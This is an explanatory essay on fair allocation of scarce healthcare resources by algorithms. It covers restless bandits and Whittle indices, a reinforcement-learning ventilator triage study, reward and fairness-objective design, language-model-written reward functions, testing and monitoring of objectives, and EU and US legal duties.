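Suppose a long-stay patient and a short-stay patient both need the only free ventilator. The long-stay patient would gain 6 QALYs and need it for 12 days, while the short-stay patient would gain 4 QALYs and need it for 4 days. A score based on benefit would rank the long-stay patient higher, which is the better choice if nobody else is coming. But if another short-stay patient arrives every 4 days, the ventilator could help three of them in those 12 days, for a total gain of 12 QALYs. The best allocation therefore depends on who is likely to arrive as well as who is waiting.

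Calculating the best policy exactly is impractical for large groups of patients. Health programmes can use a shortcut from the restless bandit model, in which a planner can help only a few people at a time while everyone's condition keeps changing. The planner calculates each person's Whittle index, which is the penalty that would have to be subtracted from the reward for each intervention to make helping that person and leaving them alone equally good in the long run. The planner then helps the people with the highest indices.

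*A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (2026) compares this index with a rule that counts only the immediate gain, using simulated patients who may stop following their treatment. In one set of simulations, the index earned 19% more reward than the rule when the programme could help 5% of patients at a time, but only 5% more when it could help 20%.

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health calls to pregnant women and new mothers, also uses restless bandits. Many women stop listening, and the bandits help choose whom health workers should phone. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, cite field results in which this approach reduced drops in engagement by about 30%. Engagement is a proxy for health, so the figure doesn't show how much healthier the women or their babies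 were.

### Learning to allocate ventilators

Li, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, trained a program to ration ventilators, assuming a hypothetical shortage. They used records of 11,773 intensive care admissions between March 2020 and January 2023, all of patients who had received a ventilator, training the program on earlier admissions and testing it on later ones.

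Each day the program predicted the long-run reward from ventilating each new patient and gave the free ventilators to the patients with the highest predictions. It could not take a ventilator from someone who still needed it. The reward was +1 when a patient left alive, −1 when one died, and −0.1 for each day on a ventilator. The program also lost points if the ethnic mix of ventilated patients differed from that of all patients who needed ventilation. The discount factor, γ, was 0.95 per day.

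These numbers strongly favor short stays. At a discount factor of 0.95 per day, a recovery two weeks from now counts about half as much as one today, and the daily penalty for using the ventilator accumulates. A patient who is certain to survive after three weeks of ventilation therefore scores about the same as one who dies on the first day. Short stays deserve some preference because they free the ventilator for others, but a program that looks ahead already counts that benefit. Still, when Li and colleagues removed the penalty, survival in their tests fell slightly, so the penalty may have helped the program learn.

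The table shows the results with 40 ventilators and a peak demand of 85. Survival is the number of survivors divided by the number there would have been without a shortage. The last column is the ratio of the lowest to the highest chance of getting a ventilator among the ethnic groups.

| Rule | Survival | Lowest group's chance ÷ highest group's |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 96.9% |
| Decision tree | 76.2% | 94.4% |
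| Youngest first | 77.2% | 86.4% |
| Organ-failure score | 80.9% | 92.4% |
| Points for organ failure and other illnesses, then age | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| Learned program, no fairness penalty | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| Learned program with fairness penalty | 85.4% | 95.2% |

The decision tree came from *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021), which also treats triage as a sequence of decisions. The tree sorts patients into just two priority levels.

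The fairness penalty caused no additional deaths in this simulation. It raised the share of Black patients who got a ventilator from 72% to 80% and lowered the share of white patients who got one from 84% to 83%. Access to ventilators therefore became more equal, though this doesn't mean that survival did.

The weight on the penalty was 1,000. If two groups send equal numbers of patients but one gets only 40% of the ventilators, the penalty is about 20 points a day, the same as for 20 deaths. Nobody could have judged by intuition whether that weight was too high. Li and colleagues tried many weights and found that survival began to fall above 1,000. At a million, the program gave survival little weight compared with equal shares. Their published formula adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. The results suggest that this error is only in the paper, but the same error in the code would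 have reversed the principle by rewarding unequal shares.

The main analysis assumes that every patient refused a ventilator dies immediately. Li and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a version that could reassign ventilators every day. The learned program's lead over the points rule was 2.1 percentage points when every refused patient died, but only 0.2 when 10% did. The records can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because every patient in them got a ventilator.

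### Fairness over people

The fairness penalty depends on running totals, which Li and colleagues included in the state. Without them, the program couldn't have learned whether ventilating a particular patient made the shares more or less equal. Fairness between individuals also requires running totals in the state.

Suppose a programme can make two home visits. Visiting patient P twice produces a benefit of 1.0 each time. Visiting P and Q once each produces 1.0 for P and 0.8 for Q. To favour whoever has had less, the designer uses the square root, the curve that illustrated priority for the worse off.

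| | P's total | Q's total | Sum of benefits | Sum of square roots of each person's total | Sum of square roots of each visit's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit P twice | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| Visit each once | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

The square root favours sharing when it is applied to each person's total, but applying it to each visit favours visiting P twice, because P's second visit then counts as much as the first. A designer could easily make this mistake, since reinforcement learning software takes a reward after every step.

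The fix is to base the reward for each visit on how much it raises the square root of that person's total benefit. A second visit to P then gets a reward of √2 − √1 = 0.41, while a first visit to Q gets √0.8 = 0.89. If the program doesn't discount these rewards, they add up to the intended objective, which is the sum of the square roots of everyone's total benefit. To calculate the rewards, the program needs a record of what each person has already received.

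Designers must also decide how far back the record of each patient's past care goes. If it restarts every January, the system will treat a patient who had ten visits in December the same as one who had none. A fair-innings rule would need a record of health over a whole lifetime, which no hospital holds. Any shorter record omits the differences between patients that arose before it began.

### Protecting the worst-off group

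Keeping totals for groups is easier. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compares three objectives for a programme that serves several groups. In its example, the programme has two units of help to allocate. Group 1 starts at 1 and gains 2 from each unit, while group 2 starts at 4 and gains 4 from each.

| Objective | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
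| Highest sum | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Highest product | 3 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

Maximising the product is the same as using the Atkinson formula with an inequality aversion of 1. In this example, it splits the help between the groups, while the worst-off rule gives all of the help to group 1.

Killian and colleagues tested these objectives in simulations. In a model of a maternal health programme, the two fairer objectives made results two to four times more equal and reduced the total reward by at most 15%. In a model of diabetes care, they sometimes made results more equal with almost no loss of reward. But in an artificial test with plenty of help available, the worst-off rule kept giving it to two groups that hardly responded. The product was biased towards small groups, because one more unit of help raises a small group's total by a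 larger percentage. Killian and colleagues corrected this by calculating the shares as if all groups were the same size.

The worst-off rule can be much more wasteful when a program has better information about one group than another. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments for two groups of equal size with equal numbers of ill people. One group has good records, so 80% of the appointments offered to it go to someone ill. The other group has poor records, and only 10% of its appointments go to someone ill. If the clinic gives every appointment to the well-documented group, it finds 80 ill people. To find equal numbers in each group, it has to give 89 appointments to the poorly documented group, and it finds only 18 people in total. If it maximises the product of the numbers found in the two groups, it splits the appointments evenly and finds 45.

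If the 10% fell to 1%, the clinic would find two people under the worst-off rule and about 40 under the product rule. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove that, in general, the loss from using the worst-off rule has no upper limit, while the loss from using their version of the product rule has one. The clinic might do better to spend some of its budget improving the records.

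### Constraints and their prices

A designer can also protect a group with a constraint, such as a minimum supply. The usual method puts a price on falling short and adjusts it during training:

new price = old price + (step size × shortfall), but never below zero

If a district must get 100 doses and the current policy sends 80, a training update with a step size of 0.05 raises the weight on the shortfall by 1. The weight keeps rising until the policy sends enough. The designer chooses the minimum, and training finds the weight needed to meet it.

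In *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method in a simulation of medical supplies in Beijing during the pandemic. A vehicle served five regions under three different sets of requirements. The trained program fully met two of the sets. The third set required minimum supplies for some regions and an equal split between low-demand and high-demand regions. The program's average violation of that set was still 37, compared with 54 for a program with no constraints. The required amounts don't contradict each other, so either the vehicle couldn't deliver them or the training failed to find out how.

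One of the requirements the program met changed meaning when it was turned into a formula. The written version was "If adequacy cannot be met, ensure equity," but the formula requires an equal split whenever supplies are not adequate, even when they could have been. A policy that gave every region nothing would satisfy the formula, because every region would get the same amount. The trained program did deliver the minimum amounts, though the formula didn't require it to.

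The reward wouldn't have prevented this either. It is highest when the vehicle moves fast and leaves few supplies behind. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a measure of efficiency, but none of its terms measures anyone's health, so everything the program does for patients comes from the constraints.

Okada uses the same kind of price to enforce the condition that no region may lose by sharing organs. In an example with two regions, a transplant is worth 2 to some patients and 1 to others. Region 1 has plenty of organs, and region 2 has many patients with a value of 2. The price needed to protect region 1 doubles its patients' values to 4 and 2, while region 2's stay at 2 and 1. Region 1's lower-value patients now tie with region 2's higher-value patients. Region 1 does better than it would alone if its patients always win the tie, and worse if they always lose. Okada therefore uses a lottery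 when patients register, which ranks 46% of region 1's lower-value patients above region 2's higher-value patients and the rest below them.

In a calculation based on American kidney data from 2023, a single national list produces 2.6% more transplants than 11 separate regional lists, but patients in four regions become less likely to get a kidney. Okada's adjusted priorities produce the same total and leave no region worse off. The model treats all kidneys as alike, so it shows what is possible in principle and doesn't predict what a real scheme would achieve.

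Some patients can also lose benefit even when their region's guarantee is met. In the two-region example, region 1's average benefit matches what it would get alone, but its lower-value patients lose more than a third of their benefit. Protecting every group of patients separately reduces the total benefit by 4.4%.

### Why equal chances need a random policy

Okada needs a lottery because no fixed ranking meets the constraint exactly. A program that only maximises expected total reward never needs one if the state contains everything relevant, because at least one of its best policies involves no randomness.

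Applying a curve that favours equality, such as a square root, to patients' benefits may not be enough to make a program use a lottery. Suppose two identical patients need a treatment worth 1, but only one can have it. After a coin toss, one patient has 1 and the other has 0, so the square roots of their actual benefits add up to 1, the same total as if the program always chose the same patient. If the designer applies the square root to each patient's *expected* benefit instead, the coin toss scores √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41, while always choosing the same patient still scores 1. Only this second version gives any value to a chance of treatment, although the two look almost the same in code.

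Randomness also matters when requests arrive one at a time. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, someone from group 1 needs it today, and someone from group 2 will need it tomorrow. Accepting every request while stock lasts always gives the ventilator to group 1, while always waiting gives it to group 2. Accepting today's request with a probability of one half gives each group an equal chance.

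Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units*, work out what such a policy can promise. Each group has a priority weight, up to 1, and the load is the expected weighted demand divided by the supply. Their policy guarantees every group at least this share of its expected demand:

priority weight ÷ (1 + load)

With a load of 1, a group with full priority is guaranteed at least half of its expected need, and a group with a weight of 0.5 is guaranteed at least a quarter. No policy can guarantee more if the pattern of arrivals may change over time. If the pattern stays the same, another policy guarantees the full-priority group at least 63% of its expected need.

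These results are mathematical proofs, and their guarantees hold on average over many repetitions. Averbakh and colleagues give the example of a food bank that distributes boxes every day, so bad luck evens out over time. A patient who needs a ventilator once gets only a fair chance of receiving it. Taurek thought this was what people were owed, but it may not satisfy the patient's family.

Okada's lottery happens once, at registration, so it is easy to check, but a patient who loses stays in the lower tier for the whole wait. Drawing again for each organ would spread the bad luck more evenly.

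### Rewards written by language models

ARMMAN's priorities change as it moves into new regions, and each change can require rewriting the reward. Behari and colleagues tried using a language model, an early version of Google's Gemini, to do this. They gave it a policy goal in plain language and a list of facts known about each woman, and it wrote several reward functions as code. A training program found a policy for each function and simulated the results. The language model then compared how good outcomes were distributed across groups defined by age, income and education, picked the reward function that best fitted the goal, and used it as a starting point for the next round.

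Behari and colleagues report that this came close to human performance, but they tested it only in simulation. The feedback also shows each group's share of all good outcomes, so a reward function could seem to help young women when it only harmed everyone else. For example, if young women have 20 of 100 good outcomes and the total drops to 67 while they still have 20, their share rises from 20% to about 30%.

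Plain language also leaves choices open. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a similar task to test a training method for language models, and one of its example goals is "Prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries." A model could turn this into code in at least two ways:

reward = engagement × (1 + young + low-income)

reward = engagement × (1 + 2 × young × low-income)

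Here "young" and "low-income" are 1 if true and 0 if not. Both formulas give a young woman on a low income a weight of 3. A young woman on a high income gets 2 under the upper formula and 1 under the lower one. The person who typed the goal may not have considered the high-income case, and probably didn't intend the weight of 3 either.

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) has a language model propose reward functions, but a separate component chooses among them using a welfare function that the user has selected. In the paper's experiments, this produced more balanced results than leaving everything to the model. The arrangement is also better because a health worker can read and dispute a stated welfare function, but can't inspect a language model's reasons for preferring one piece of code.

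### A fairness term that measures cost

People also give terms misleading names. Cha, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Behavioral Optimization of QALY-Based Incentive Systems*, study how health systems balance benefit against cost. Their objective is:

(1 − γ) × QALYs − γ × cost

Cha and colleagues call γ in this formula "fairness sensitivity" (it is not a discount factor) and say it captures aversion to inequality or excessive spending. But the formula contains only total QALYs and total cost, so the score is the same whether the QALYs go to the sickest patients or the healthiest. Raising γ only penalizes spending more heavily.

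Treatment A in the running example gains 1.5 QALYs and costs £30,000, or 1.2 units of £25,000. With γ at 0.5, it scores 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15, half its net health benefit at a threshold of £25,000 per QALY. With γ at 0.6, it scores 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12, and the system rejects it. A minister who raised "fairness" from 0.5 to 0.6 would have cut the threshold from £25,000 to about £16,700 per QALY. The score for Treatment B, which is for the most severely ill patients, would fall from −0.1 to −0.32.

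## Testing an objective before and after it is put to use

The "fairness" setting in Cha and colleagues' formula only penalises spending, but a reader has to study the formula to notice. Designers can find the problem faster by testing the program with two groups who gain the same QALYs at the same cost, one much sicker than the other. No setting makes the program rank the sicker group higher. Designers can run tests like this before launch, but they need other tests once patients depend on the result.

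### Pairs with an agreed order

The easiest test uses pairs of cases that nearly everyone would rank the same way, whatever their principles. The pairs below suit an objective whose designers say it maximises health gain, gives extra weight to severe illness and treats disabled people as equals. Both treatments in each pair cost the same.

| Pair | Agreed order | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
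| Two equally ill patients, one gaining 2 QALYs and the other 1 | Larger gain first | A plus sign where there should be a minus |
| Two patients gaining 1 QALY each, one losing 96% of remaining health and the other 15% | Sicker patient first | No severity term, or one that measures something else |
| A dying patient whom treatment can't help, and a mildly ill one who would gain 1 QALY | Mildly ill patient first | Severity added to benefit instead of multiplying it |
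| Two patients who will each die now or live ten more years, one of whom has impaired mobility | Tie | Added years that count for less because of disability |

QALYs with NICE's severity weights pass the first three tests but fail the fourth. Both patients in the last pair would get the top weight of 1.7, but the one with impaired mobility would still score lower. An American hospital that rationed a life-saving treatment this way could break the 2024 federal rule on disability.

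People who disagree about principles should choose the pairs together, before anyone sees a score. Developers working alone may pick cases they already know the program gets right.

Pairs of options whose ranking is agreed can narrow down a weight, but they seldom determine it. Suppose everyone accepts that 1 QALY for treatment B's patients should come before 1.2 QALYs for A's patients, but after 3 QALYs for A's patients. The severity weight for B's patients must then lie between 1.2 and 3, which is still a wide range.

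### How far a weight can move

In the running example, if A's patients get no extra weight, B ranks above A only if B's severity weight exceeds 1.5. C gains 1.2 QALYs and A gains 1.5, so C ranks above A only if C's weight exceeds 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25. The table compares these switching points with NICE's weights and with the median weights from Hayes and colleagues' survey.

| Result | Weight needed | NICE's weight | Survey's median weight |
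|---|---|---|---|
| B beats A | Above 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.61 |
| C beats A | Above 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| B has a positive net benefit at £25,000 per QALY | Above 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.61 |
| C has a positive net benefit at £25,000 per QALY | Above 1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |

C falls only 0.05 short of second place under NICE's weights. B needs a smaller weight to be worth funding than to rank first, because to be worth funding, its weighted benefit only has to exceed the 1.2 QALYs it displaces.

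Testing one weight at a time can mislead. With the survey's weights, B still beats A, but it would need a weight above 1.2 × 1.75 = 2.1 to overtake C. The ranking also depends on the estimated health gain. With a weight of 1.7, B falls behind A if its gain is below 0.88 QALYs, 12% less than the estimate.

If a ranking stays the same under every weight that somebody seriously defends, nobody needs to settle the exact weight. If the ranking changes, the designers should publish the weight at which it changes and say who decided whether to set the weight above or below that point.

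### Replaying past cases

The next step is to run the objective on old records and compare the resulting allocations with the actual ones. This can reveal large effects that no pair of cases would show, such as a region losing most of its organs. But the records reflect how people behaved under the old rules, and people may behave differently under the new ones.

Suppose a hospital has 20 courses of a scarce treatment for 100 patients. Without it, half of the 20 inpatients and 5% of the 80 outpatients will die. A rule that puts inpatients first would treat 10 of the 14 people who would otherwise die. After launch, doctors learn that admission brings priority, and they admit 20 more patients who are no sicker than the average outpatient. Now 40 inpatients compete for 20 courses. If the program can't distinguish the new inpatients from the original ones, it will treat an average of 5.5 of the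 14, rather than the 10 predicted in simulation.

Designers can rerun the simulation with different guesses about behaviour. With 10 extra admissions the rule reaches 7 people, and with 40 it reaches 4. They can also let the program score live patients for a few months while staff decide as before. This will expose missing or late data but not gaming, because nobody has a reason to game a score that doesn't affect decisions yet. Launching in a few hospitals first is a better test for gaming.

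Simulations also leave out patients who never got a referral and rules that the designers didn't know were important. The forecasts for the American lung score were wrong for patients with blood type O because the simulations left out such a rule.

### Results for each group

Designers should break down both the simulated and the real results by age, disability, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. For each group they need to know how many people needed treatment, how many got it, how much health they gained and what happened to those still waiting. They should also check combinations of these characteristics, because looking at one at a time can hide differences. Suppose a program treats 60 of 100 younger men, 40 of 100 older men, 40 of 100 younger women and 60 of 100 older women. Separate tables by age and by sex would show that half of each group was treated.

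In a small group, a real gap in treatment rates could easily look like chance. If 20 of 40 patients get treatment, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Pooling several years of data helps, as does reading the individual cases.

A gap between groups doesn't prove that the objective is unfair. The age effect in the UK liver score, for example, may partly reflect a real difference in risk. It is still worth writing down, before the objective is put to use, which gaps the principles allow, because people can find a justification for almost any gap afterwards.

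These checks need sensitive data, which hospitals may hesitate to use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now allows organisations that develop or use AI to process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The EU previously gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems.

### A trigger for revision

Monitoring achieves little unless someone has said in advance what result will lead to a review. NICE did this for its severity weights by setting an average weight that would trigger an investigation. Deaths are harder to monitor because they vary by chance.

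Suppose 200 patients are waiting and 10% normally die each quarter, so about 20 deaths are expected. A new score raises the true rate to 13%, or 26 deaths. The designers have to decide how many deaths in a quarter should trigger a review.

| Deaths that start a review | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of noticing the real rise within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | About 10% | About 75% |
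| 26 | About 35% | About 95% |

With the higher trigger, there is a one in four chance that a year will pass, with about 24 extra deaths, before the plan requires a review. A false alarm takes some staff time, so the lower trigger seems the better choice here. The plan should also say who carries out the review, how soon, and which rule applies in the meantime, because otherwise the review can drag on while the problem continues.

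### Checking for coherence

A formula can pass all these tests and still conflict with an agency's other policies. In *The ethical canary*, Charlton and DiStefano propose checking all of a priority-setter's commitments, which they sort into values (such as justice), principles (such as treating similar cases alike), standards (such as a limit on cost per QALY) and judgements about particular cases. If the commitments all support one another, the agency has reached what Rawls called narrow reflective equilibrium. Wide reflective equilibrium also includes background theories of justice and health, which is more than an agency could realistically manage.

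Charlton and DiStefano give the example of an American insurer that has promised to treat similar cases alike and to cover new treatments only if they are likely to improve total health. It breaks both promises when it covers a cancer drug that fails its cost-effectiveness standard, having rejected similar drugs before. The insurer can amend its principles or standards, if it has a morally sound way to do so, or it can reconsider the drug.

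Incoherence is a warning sign, but it doesn't show what has gone wrong. A vested interest may have swayed the decision, or the case may be of a new kind that the policy will soon be updated to cover. Because of this second possibility, Charlton and DiStefano worry only about conflicts that persist.

They also require claims to support each other, not just to be consistent. "This chair is brown" and "today is Thursday" are consistent, but neither supports the other. NICE's severity weights seem to lack this support too. A weight of 1.7 is consistent with the principle of helping the severely ill, but the principle gives no reason to prefer it to 1.5, since the number came from an old budget.

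A program easily passes part of the coherence check because it applies the same formula to every case. Comparing its rankings with the decisions of people who overrule it is more informative. If nurses move patients with chest pain up the list in 30% of cases and hardly ever move them down, either the program underrates chest pain or the nurses are too cautious. The hospital has to resolve this disagreement to be coherent, but coherence doesn't determine whether the program or the nurses should change.

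Coherence also cannot prove that a system is just, as Charlton and DiStefano accept. As a safeguard, they require the judgements to come from impartial, thoughtful people. This would rule out allocation by race but leaves open how much age or severity should count, so two agencies with opposite views on age could both pass. That is acceptable where people reasonably disagree, but it means the method is better at rejecting a weight than at choosing one.

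### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One category covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care, or to grant and withdraw them. Another covers emergency calls, ambulance dispatch and the triage of emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples:

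| System | High-risk under these categories? |
|---|---|
| Prioritising patients in an emergency department, without clinical assessment | Yes |
| Sharing out a local authority's limited home-care hours | Yes |
| Inviting people to screening after checking their eligibility | Yes |
| Identifying people who need preventive care, if this doesn't affect their access | No |
| Estimating healing times to manage hospital beds | No |
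| Scheduling medical appointments | No |

A system stays in the high-risk class even when a person makes the final decision, because the class depends on the purpose its provider intends. This rule is sensible, but the last two rows look too lenient. Software that schedules appointments can set priorities by determining who waits three weeks and who waits three months.

Most of the duties don't apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the two categories above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, which can include triage software that counts as a medical device. The Commission must publish final guidelines on classification by August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a private hospital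 might have a reason to leave an old tool unrepaired. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Once the duties apply, hospitals that use a high-risk system must monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and give trained staff the authority to oversee it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* adds that they must suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Public bodies must also assess its likely effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. These duties would support a good testing plan, but a hospital still has to choose its own trigger.

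A US federal rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bars health organisations that receive federal money from using such tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. These organisations must also look for and reduce discrimination in tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics. The rule covers tools that assess health, recommend care or determine eligibility. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that it does not cover tools for scheduling or staffing. In October 2025 a court struck down the parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity, but the rest remains in force, according to the Federal Register (2026).

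One weakness of the duty to search is that it starts from a tool's inputs. The program that used cost as a proxy for illness didn't use race, so a hospital that checked only whether race was an input would not have flagged it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to compare results by race to discover the problem. The government hasn't prescribed a particular remedy. The National Law Review lists ways a hospital might evaluate its tools, including asking the developer, reading the medical literature and analysing complaints.

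### Notice, reasons and appeal

Patients can't question a program they don't know about. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system in these categories helps make decisions about them. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people significantly affected by such a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements if they think the decision harms their health, safety or rights. This article wasn't among those postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so it isn't clear that patients can rely on it yet.

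The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A ranked score can help with some challenges. Suppose a UK kidney patient has 1,450 points after losing 200 because the donor was 20 years older, and the person who gets the offer has 1,600. A useful letter would tell the patient that they were 150 points short, equal to 150 days of waiting, and that they would have come first without the age deduction.

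Citing the score in the letter doesn't justify the deduction. Having fewer points explains the patient's place in the order, but the patient may want to know why a 20-year age gap should outweigh six months of waiting, and the people who set the rule have to answer that. The score also can't show that the patient's blood tests were up to date or that an average prediction fits this patient. If a lottery decided the case, an honest explanation would state that the patient lost a fair draw and give the grounds for treating the candidates as equal.

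Different complaints need different kinds of appeal. The hospital can correct a wrong blood result the same day. A clinical panel can consider a patient whose condition the formula doesn't fit, as the UK's liver panel does for people who fail the listing criteria. An objection to a weight in the formula should go to the body that sets it. Accountability for reasonableness requires that this body be able to change the rule.

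The timing of an appeal over a scarce organ matters as much as its grounds, because a liver that has gone to someone else can't be taken back if the appeal succeeds. Patients and their doctors therefore need to see the inputs and the score while the patient is still waiting. Hospitals should also count successful appeals by cause and by patient group. If ten patients with the same disease win appeals for the same reason, later patients in the same position shouldn't have to appeal.
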